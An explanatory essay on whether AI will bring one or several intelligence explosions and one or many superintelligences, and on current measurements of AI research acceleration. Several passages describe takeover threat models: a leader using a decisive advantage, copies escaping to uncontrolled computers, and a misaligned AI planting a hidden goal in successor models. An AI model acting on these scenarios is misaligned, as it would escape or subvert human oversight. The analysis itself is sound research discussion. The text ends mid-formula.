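### One curve through all of history

The same history can also look like a single explosion that has been going on for twelve thousand years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits world output since 10,000 BC with one equation, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and random shocks push it up or down. On Roodman's chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line. Under the equation, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the fit is a reason to take seriously either a great acceleration, most plausibly from AI, or a collapse.

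It is hard to say which model describes the data better. In Hanson's comparison, a single accelerating curve missed the data by an average of 10%, while his three-mode model missed by 1.7%. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and the single curve has at most three, so his should fit better for that reason alone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* observed that people in this debate rarely measure the trade-off between simplicity and fit systematically.

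Hanson's and Roodman's models both fit recent growth poorly. In Hanson's preferred model, industry and the older economy contribute equally in 2020, so the growth rate then should be the average of their two rates, doubling output about every 12.5 years. According to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Roodman's equation says growth should speed up, but output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant 1.7% a year since 1820. That is almost five doublings at a steady rate, so if AI now made American incomes grow several times faster, the three-doubling test would count this as a new explosion, not a continuation of the Industrial Revolution. Roodman thinks the steadiness may be temporary, and in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* he points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. He treats these slowdowns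 as fluctuations along one curve, but they could equally be gaps between separate explosions.

The two pictures also agree if the modes continue, because, as Roodman notes, a series of Hanson's revolutions would add up to a singularity. Suppose the next mode doubles every 16 days and lasts for nine doublings, or 144 days. If the one after that is 144 times faster, it lasts one day, and its successor lasts ten minutes. Each passes the three-doubling test, but anyone living through them would experience a single event lasting about five months. The ten-minute mode is unrealistic because building and testing things takes time, but a forecast of several explosions is of little use unless it also gives the length of the pauses between them in months or years.

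### Why the singularity always looks near

Kevin Kelly called the singularity a mirage because the point where exponential growth seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, and on a chart of those years the line is nearly flat for the first half and nearly vertical at the end. On a twenty-year chart, the line reaches about a million. Year ten is then only a tenth of a percent of the way up, and the steep part is near year twenty. When Kelly reposted his essay on The Technium, he added that the singularity would still seem about to happen even if the real shift had already taken place.

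Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he thought the level a curve has reached matters as well as its shape. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand people cared. Its growth from 10 million to 80 million ten years later looks identical on a logarithmic chart, but it changed the world.

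They also disagreed about a Kurzweil chart showing major events in evolution and technology coming faster and faster. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its line to the present, which seemed to show that the singularity was happening right then. Kurzweil correctly called the extension invalid because the time axis was a logarithmic scale of years before the present, which gives more and more room to recent years and never reaches today. Roodman's chart has a similar axis, but for years until 2050. The ninety years from 1950 to 2040 take up more of it than the ten thousand years from 10,000 BC to AD 1, which is partly why the invention of farming looks so gentle. His statistical estimates don't depend on the chart.

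Kelly's argument works against anyone who calls the steep part of an exponential curve an event, because the growth rate is constant and there is no explosion. But it doesn't work against Hanson. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, steady growth is a straight line and a change of growth mode is a bend, which stays at the same date wherever the chart ends.

### Three loops and four pathways

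AI could cause more than one explosion because it can speed up its own development in several ways, some much slower than others. Forethought's "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" describes three such feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Each round takes as long as it takes to run experiments and train a new model, usually months or less. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. This takes longer because engineers have to test each design and get a factory to produce it reliably. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by building more factories. Today a factory takes years to build, and it needs specialized machines and a large supply of electricity.

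An explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip technology, or on all three loops. The paper argues that even if the software loop never takes off or soon stalls, the slower loops could still cause an explosion later. If the software loop took off and then stalled, and the factories restarted the acceleration several years later, there would be two explosions.

Genewein and colleagues instead divide the routes from human-level AI to superintelligence into four. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data, or they could discover a fundamentally different way of building AI. Large numbers of human-level AIs could work together in companies or markets and become superintelligent as a group, or AI could improve AI. These routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up the others. But Genewein and colleagues also think researchers may look harder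 for a new approach if scaling hits a ceiling. This could create a pause, with progress slowing to a steady pace for some years until a discovery speeds it up again.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that AI may bring a series of transformative changes instead of a single great step. These are changes to society, and one explosion can cause many of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to squeeze a century of technological progress into a few years, with many challenges following in quick succession. They list new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races for resources in space, all of which could come from one uninterrupted burst of research.

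Society could also change greatly without any further explosion, so the number of upheavals is a poor guide to the number of explosions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment growth slows. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Today's best AI could then become cheap enough for almost anyone to use, and could transform many industries, even if the most capable systems stopped improving.

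### How the loops could merge

The case for one explosion is that the software loop might be fast enough to drive everything else. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a single chain in which AI speeds up AI research, superintelligence soon solves robotics and makes rapid progress in other sciences, and an industrial explosion follows. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly traces three feedback loops to one cause, an AI that can do the work of a human employee.

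The early steps in this process could be very quick. Genewein and colleagues think AI could soon make up for the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research. Once AI can do such research, a company could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If a software breakthrough produced a million capable researchers, their owners could put half of them to work on chips and robots the same day. But many of those researchers would have to wait for experiments, and Genewein and colleagues expect manufacturing to slow the loop.

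Whether there is one explosion or two depends on whether software alone can keep growth accelerating until the first new chips and factories are ready. If it can, there is no pause. If the easy software improvements run out after one year and the factories take four, there is a three-year pause between the explosions. Aschenbrenner's chain is plausible up to the point where it requires physical construction. A pause before the industrial stage seems more likely than not, unless AI drastically shortens construction or software improvements last for years.

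### One timeline, two counts

Suppose the output of AI research has been doubling once a year, and that AI takes over the research at the start of 2030.

| Period | What drives growth | Time per doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Better software | 6, 3, 2, then 1 month | 16-fold |
| 2031–2033 | New chips from existing factories | 9 months each | 16-fold |
| 2034 | Chips from factories that AI and robots built | 6, 3, 2, then 1 month | 16-fold |

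People living through these years would see two explosions. The first ends when the easy software improvements run out, and for three years growth is steady, though faster than in the 2020s. In 2032 many people might reasonably say that the singularity is over. The steady period contains four doublings, so there are also two explosions by the three-doubling test.

A historian in 2300 might have figures only for the start of 2030 and the start of 2035. Research output rose 4,096-fold between those dates, doubling every five months on average, compared with every twelve months before. The historian would see a single jump. Someone with complete records would also see a single jump if they counted a pause only when output doubled five times at a steady rate.

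If AI and robots instead finish the factories in October 2031, the steady period lasts nine months and contains only one doubling. That is too short to separate two explosions, so the same loops, run in the same order, count as one explosion.

### What would tell them apart

The most direct evidence is a chart of growth on a logarithmic scale. After a first burst, a long straight stretch would point to several explosions, and a line that kept getting steeper would point to one. Nobody can recognize a three-doubling pause in the acceleration until it is nearly over, and at nine months per doubling, such a pause lasts more than two years.

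Other evidence could come earlier. AI companies could test whether software keeps improving when researchers get no more chips. If progress soon stalls, a pause is likely, because the next burst has to wait for hardware. Forecasters could also track how long it takes to bring a chip design to mass production and to build a working factory. If AI cut the time to build a factory from four years to six months, the case for a single explosion would be much stronger.

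Hanson's account of how modes begin suggests looking for small sectors that steadily grow much faster than the whole economy. If robot-built factories supplied one chip in ten thousand, but their output doubled every month, they would match the output of all other chip factories in a little over a year. Someone who noticed this during a calm period would have good reason to expect a second explosion, even though total growth had barely changed.

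## One superintelligence or many

However many intelligence explosions there are, they could produce one superintelligence, a handful or billions. Counting AI systems is harder than counting people. If a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it, we could count that as one system or a million.

### How to count AI systems

The copies could be called one system for any of three reasons. They might share weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. They might share goals, so that they all work toward the same outcomes. Or they might share control, so that some person or procedure can settle disagreements between copies and make them comply.

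One of these can be present without the others, even in ordinary cases.

| Case | Shared weights? | Shared goals? | Shared control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with 10,000 employees | No, every brain is different | Partly | Yes, on company business |
| One model serving a million users | Yes | No, users give it different tasks | Split between the developer and the users |
| Two copies that rival companies have each retrained for a year | Less and less | Perhaps | No |

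A company with ten thousand employees can correctly be counted as ten thousand people, as in a census, or as one company, as in court. The employees have separate brains, and many of them care more about their pay than about the company's plans, but the board can still decide to close a factory and have it closed.

The model with many users is harder to count. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit use it, and one copy drafts the claim while another looks for weaknesses in it. For predicting who will win, the copies count as two systems because they are working against each other. But if the model tends to invent legal precedents, every copy does, and the developer can correct them all with one update, so for an engineer looking for the flaw they count as one.

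Copies can also diverge. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) points out that AI agents can already split in two, give the new copies different parts of a task and then recombine the results. If copies' weights change as they learn on the job, then under a strict rule that different weights mean different systems, a million copies would be a million systems by the end of the first day. A looser rule would need a limit on how much the weights could differ, and any limit would be arbitrary.

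Shared goals are a better reason to expect copies to act as one, but only if the copies want the same thing to happen in the world, whoever benefits. Two copies that both want to eradicate malaria can cooperate without a boss. But if each wants to make as much money as possible for its own owner, they may be competitors even though their instructions are identical.

Control matters most to the prediction of a single superintelligence, because people care whether one mind could decide the future by itself, and it could do so only if nothing could overrule it. A reasonable test is whether two parts that wanted incompatible things would both have to obey some procedure that settles the dispute. If so, they are one system, and otherwise they are two. Copies that want all the same outcomes also count as one, since they never need the procedure. By this test, the company's million copies are one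 system for as long as the developer can correct them all. They would become many if they escaped to computers that nobody controlled and began to pursue different things.

### The case for a single winner

A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, doesn't have to be an AI. Yudkowsky gave several examples in a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They included a superintelligence that alone had advanced nanotechnology, a federal world government with its own military, and a kind of operating system for the galaxy that an 80% majority could change.

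The claim that there will be one system could mean that there will be only one superintelligence or that there will be a singleton. A world government with a million superintelligences under it would be a singleton. There could also be only one superintelligence and no singleton, if nuclear-armed states could still destroy its data centers.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case for a single winner. It defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project dominate the world completely. A project that reaches superintelligence well before its rivals might gain such an advantage, and might then use it to stop them and form a singleton.

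Whether the leader gains the advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, a rival three months behind won't have started its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably produce one winner and one lasting decades probably several, while one lasting months or years could produce either outcome.

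The leader might also fail to use its advantage. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did, but did not use that lead to take over the world. It may not have been able to, since it had few bombs at first. Bostrom argued that an AI might be less hesitant than a government, because governments consist of people who disagree and dislike enormous gambles.

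### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of a "fast, local increase in capability" that takes weeks or hours and produces an AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson also expects explosive growth, but across the whole world economy, which his model of history predicts will eventually double every week or two. He doubted that one project could grow so much faster than everyone else.

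Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He thought the nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

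Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap tends to be large if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small if competitors can copy one another, follow common standards or buy parts from one another. The first living things seem to have wiped out every other form of life on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrial countries gained much less over their neighbors. Hanson attributed the smaller gains mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected that to continue. In a later essay, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he added that innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy".

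Yudkowsky replied that self-improving AI would break this pattern because an AI could redesign its own intelligence, whereas Engelbart's mouse did not improve Engelbart's brain.

Yudkowsky also distinguished three possible situations:

1. Progress is smooth enough that nobody wins everything, even if competitors keep their technology secret.
2. Progress is steeper, so that a competitor who shares nothing can pull ahead of everyone. If they all share, nobody dominates.
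3. Progress contains cliffs. Even after years of sharing, one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over the world.

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably belonged in the second group and AI in the third. Hanson answered that nearly any technology can look like a winner-take-all contest if people expect their rivals to treat it as one. He said Yudkowsky needed a very good additional argument to show that AI is more of a winner-take-all contest than any earlier invention.

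Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how large the jump in capability would be. Hanson reasoned that an AI that could take over the world would have to be more capable than billions of people combined, and that it would start out less capable than one person. He put the total growth at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings. If this happened within a week, the AI would double in capability about every three hours. Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed his view. He expected an AI to take some number of years to reach a critical point, and then to need an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology. He added that his argument would hold even if the explosion took two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years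 was difficult but not unheard of.

James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post for the debate, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky might both be right, but about different periods. Hanson was mostly describing the years after human-level AI first appears, and Yudkowsky the last days before a full intelligence explosion. If these periods are far apart, there could be a long period with many competitors followed by a short one with a single winner.

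AI has since developed in a way neither expected. Hanson thought it would begin with emulated human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, and that Paul Christiano has succeeded Hanson as the main defender of gradual change. Yudkowsky expected deep insights to matter most, and thought a small group of programmers could teach an AI enough to get it started. The leading models instead come from large companies that depend on suppliers around the world and whose rivals often match their products within months. So far this resembles the leaky, interdependent industry that Hanson described. But Yudkowsky's claim concerned what happens once AI can redesign itself with little help, and this evidence comes from a period when people still did much of the research.

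### Services and societies instead of one mind

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a part or testing a program. AI research could be divided in the same way, with one service suggesting a new training method, another writing the code and a third checking the results. AI would then improve AI very quickly without any single program improving itself, and people could have superhuman help with every task without building one mind that has goals of its own.

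Drexler's model shows that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a single agent, but not that people will be content with services. Someone who wants to run a business often prefers one assistant that handles the whole job to many tools that each handle part of it, and AI companies now sell general-purpose agents for this reason. Even a collection of services would count as one system by the test for control if one company owned them all and could redirect them to a single purpose.

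Evans and his coauthors, who belong to a research team at Google, go further and call the idea of a single enormous mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier intelligence explosions came from new kinds of groups rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe. Evans and his coauthors expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city.

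In *A World of Views* (2014), Veitas and Weinbaum similarly imagined people, machines and organizations forming temporary alliances. They thought a society depends more on how its members interact than on what each member is like.

Evans and colleagues rely partly on experiments that two of them ran with other researchers on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers found that the models' reasoning reads like a conversation among people with different points of view, who question one another, check claims and resolve disagreements. They prompted and strengthened this kind of conversation, and concluded that it was a cause of the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. They also found that models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational.

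These results don't support the conclusion that superintelligence will be plural, because all the voices in such a conversation come from one model with one set of weights, and its developer can shut them off together. If debate improves reasoning and one model can hold the debate by itself, then a single superintelligence could have the benefits of a society without any equals, just as one person can argue both sides of a question before deciding. The conversational style may also come partly from training on human writing, which is full of arguments, so a different kind of AI might reason well without it.

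The historical argument is better, since human achievements do depend on cooperation. But people had to cooperate because no brain can hold everything a civilization knows, and nobody can copy a brain. Both limits are weaker for machines. Evans and colleagues also observe that a corporation or state has a single legal identity and acts as a body no member fully controls, and they think billions of people and AIs could form something similar. That seems right, but it means even a very large and varied society could end up acting as one.

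### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one always three months behind the other. The gap in their capabilities at any moment depends on how capability grows.

If capability doubles every six months, a project with a three-month lead is 2<sup>3/6</sup>, or about 1.41, times as capable as its rival. This ratio stays constant, even after ten years, when both projects are about a million times more capable than when they began.

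Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, as it is in some models of self-improving AI. The leader's capability is C/(t* − t), where t* is the date at which the formula gives infinity. The follower has the capability that the leader had three months earlier, which is C/(t* − t + 3) if we measure time in months. Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

(t* − t + 3)/(t* − t) = 1 + 3/(t* − t).

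| Time left until t* | Leader's advantage, hyperbolic growth | Leader's advantage, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1 month | 4 | 1.41 |
| 9 days | 11 | 1.41 |
| 1 day | 91 | 1.41 |

(The last two rows count three months as 90 days.) With a year to go, the hyperbolic race is closer than the exponential one, so a small gap between the leaders at that stage is weak evidence of how the race will end.

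The leader's advantage can become enormous without a mathematical singularity. Suppose the leader's capability starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite. A leader three months ahead of a rival on the same path is 1.4 times as capable at the start, 4.3 times after two years and about 350 times after four.

The leader's advantage stops growing if the growth rate stops increasing. If new generations of AI can't arrive any faster and capability settles into doubling once a month, a project with a three-month lead stays 8 times as capable as the follower. If both projects have the same maximum capability, the follower catches up three months after the leader reaches it.

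Whether one system ends up without equals depends largely on whether growth is exponential or faster. Steady exponential growth preserves the existing order, in which several projects are close together. Faster-than-exponential growth turns a small lead into a large one if it lasts long enough and the leader acts before the others catch up.

The calculation also assumes that each project learns only from itself. If the follower can copy the leader's methods, a three-month lead may shrink to three weeks. When the leader is nine days from t*, a three-week lead puts it ahead by a factor of only 3.3. A leader might instead lengthen its lead by sabotaging its rivals.

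The calculation also doesn't show how large an advantage has to be to count as decisive. Hanson's list of conditions includes how sensitive success is to quality. In chess, a slightly better player will probably win a long match, even if many of the games are drawn. But a laboratory that works eleven times as fast as another may be unable to defeat an army, at least until it has turned its research into weapons or something else that an army can't resist.

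### How far apart the leading models are

So far no company has a large lead over the rest. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists October scores for five leading models, from four companies in two countries, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The scores were within five points of one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53.

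Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. Companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret, and researchers measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with these closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well.

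| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out | Days behind on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between November 4, when Moonshot released the model's weights, and December 3, though the model got no worse. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so a single reading can mislead. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind on average since January 2026.

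The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure could be closer to the truth. At one doubling every six months, a nine-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.41 for a three-month lead. Under hyperbolic growth, when the leader is nine days from the singularity, a nine-month lead puts it ahead by a factor of 31.

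All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. For example, an internal version of Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. If one project did begin to pull ahead of the others, people outside the company might well be unable to test its best system.

Open weights also affect how many systems there are. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone with enough hardware could run and retrain it. The copies all started with the same weights, but nobody can correct or shut down all of them, so by the test for control they are many systems.

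### How many could become one

Several superintelligences might still end up as a singleton if they reached an agreement. Suppose one AI is twice as capable as another and therefore has a two in three chance of winning a war between them, and that the war would destroy half of what they were fighting over. Out of a total of 100, the stronger AI can expect about 33 from fighting and the weaker one about 17. If they instead divide everything 67 to 33, each gets about twice as much.

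The agreement would be hard to sustain. Under hyperbolic growth, a three-month lead that makes one AI twice as strong as the other today makes it 11 times as strong in less than three months. The stronger AI would then win a war with probability 11/12, and such a one-sided war might destroy only a tenth of the total. It could expect about 83% of the original total from fighting, more than the 67% it agreed to. The weaker AI can predict this, so it has a reason to attack early or to refuse any deal that the other could later break.

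In a discussion with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that AIs might make binding agreements by examining each other's source code or by monitoring each other continuously. He also imagined a central system, run by majority vote, that would prevent its members from attacking one another. Alternatively, two AIs could merge into one system by jointly designing a new AI that weights their goals two to one, checking that it does so, and handing over their power to it.

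People can't look inside each other's heads to check whether a promise is sincere. Machines might be able to inspect each other this way, but it would be hard with today's AI models, whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that even their developers only partly understand. Each machine would also have to be sure that the other had not hidden a copy of itself.

Yudkowsky thought the alternative to a singleton was terrible. Without some central authority over property, he expected powerful agents to devote vast resources to defense and to race one another to seize everything within reach. Veitas and Weinbaum expected abundance to remove the need for such competition, leaving agents free to cooperate or not. Whether abundance would do so depends on what the agents want, because no finite supply will satisfy two agents that each want as much matter and energy as possible.

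Many systems could also come to act as one without any bargain. In a paper for Forethought, Ord warns that a misaligned AI doing AI research might deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. If five rival companies used the same model to build their next ones, all five new models could end up with the same hidden goal. They would then act as one when that goal was at stake, even though they had different names, owners and weights.

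Governments might also reduce the number of decision-makers. Carl Shulman, who also contributed to the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a powerful technology to a private company. He was writing about emulated brains, but the argument applies equally to other kinds of AI. A government that took over every project on its territory would turn several competitors into one, and two governments that agreed to enforce common rules everywhere could form a singleton.

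Evans and colleagues hope that many AIs will check one another's power, as the branches of the American government do. These checks could prevent any one AI from ruling the rest, but they would not necessarily prevent a singleton. The United States is still one country with one army even though the president, Congress and the courts often block one another.

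## What can be forecast, and what current measurements show

Stripe's founders date the singularity to January 1, 2026, while Kurzweil expects it around 2045. These forecasts can't be ranked against each other, because they mean different things by the word. Forecasters often grade a prediction by its Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 if it doesn't. "The singularity will happen by 2030" can't be scored, because there is no agreed test for whether it has happened.

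### Three questions with answers

"When will the singularity happen?" could be asking when machines will overtake people, when progress will speed up, or when one system will leave the others behind. A referee could settle each of these:

1. By the end of 2028, will one AI system beat all of 20 human teams on a list of 100 programming and AI research tasks, fixed in January 2027? Each team has five professional engineers, a week per task and the software of January 1, 2024, without AI assistants.
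2. During 2027, will the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rise by at least 30 points? The version of the index in use on January 1 counts.
3. On December 31, 2027, will the leading company have a model, released at least 180 days earlier, that still scores higher on that index than every other company's best?

The hardest part of the first question is getting people to do the tasks. In a July note on measuring AI agents, METR (2026) observed that most good benchmarks for improving AI training algorithms have no human baseline, or only one for 8 or 40 hours of work. Existing human baselines are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed how long people take on METR's tasks and found that counting failed human attempts raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic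 error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that would move the date at which an AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every variation, so forecasts of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than forecasts of how long they are.

The 30 points in the second question are about twice the recent pace. On Epoch AI's list, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of roughly 15 points a year.

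The third question allows 180 days because shorter leads may be noise. GPT-5.2 Pro came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and scored two points higher, but Epoch AI's margins of error for the two overlap. At 15 points a year, an error of two points equals about seven weeks of progress.

Forecasting any of these also requires guessing whether governments or companies will slow AI down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that its figures would probably shift if companies coordinated on pace. Chalmers dealt with this by adding "absent defeaters" to his premises. A forecaster can account for it by giving two probabilities, one with a binding agreement to slow down and one without.

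### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Both dates are now out of date, but the gap shows how much a forecast can depend on whether people picture tasks or jobs.

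The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. A system can meet the criteria of the first entirely on a computer, but the second also requires it to be able to assemble a model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. An AI that did all of a scientist's desk work might settle the first question and leave the second open for years because it couldn't assemble the car.

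Questions about the present have the same problem. A survey METR (2026) published in May asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median reported increase in speed was 3 times, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Both answers could be true, since people with a fast assistant may do many small jobs that weren't worth doing before. When the question was worded the same way for each date, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

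"4x more productive" can also mean several things. Staff at Anthropic reported roughly that gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which the company would be just as happy with no AI if its technical employees could do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The author thought the claim was very unlikely to be true in this sense. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

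Forecasts of automated AI research differ partly because they describe different events. A February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's own figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd had newer data, but his first forecast is also compatible with Kwa's, because Claude could lead most of the research in 2027 while people still did far more than 1% of it.

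### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

The best outside evidence that AI is accelerating AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks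 than its rivals' are.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7 rather than 2. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

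Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, like those in benchmarks.

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. A forecasting question with a threshold of 2 would have resolved as "no", even though 1.97 and 2 are indistinguishable with data this noisy. Asking for probabilities at several thresholds, such as 1.5, 2 and 3, avoids this problem. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly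 have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepts the speed-up but doubts the explanation. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to AI agents, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and Anthropic may just have adopted the same training method later.

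This is the best alternative explanation, and it partly agrees with METR, which also thinks AI was not the main cause at first. The two explanations make different predictions, because a new training method increases the slope once, while AI that keeps getting better at research should increase it again without any new method.

The data also fit other explanations. On *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another LessWrong user fitted the AECI scores fairly well with a sudden jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are compatible with a jump and no change in slope, but the scores of unreleased models rule that out. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of AI capability and found it on three, around the time that reasoning models appeared. On the fourth, which was based on a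 coding test with only five attempts per task, a single straight line fitted best.

### OpenAI's loss data

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a different kind of measurement. Before a language model learns to reason or follow instructions, it learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is

−(1/N) Σ log p<sub>i</sub>

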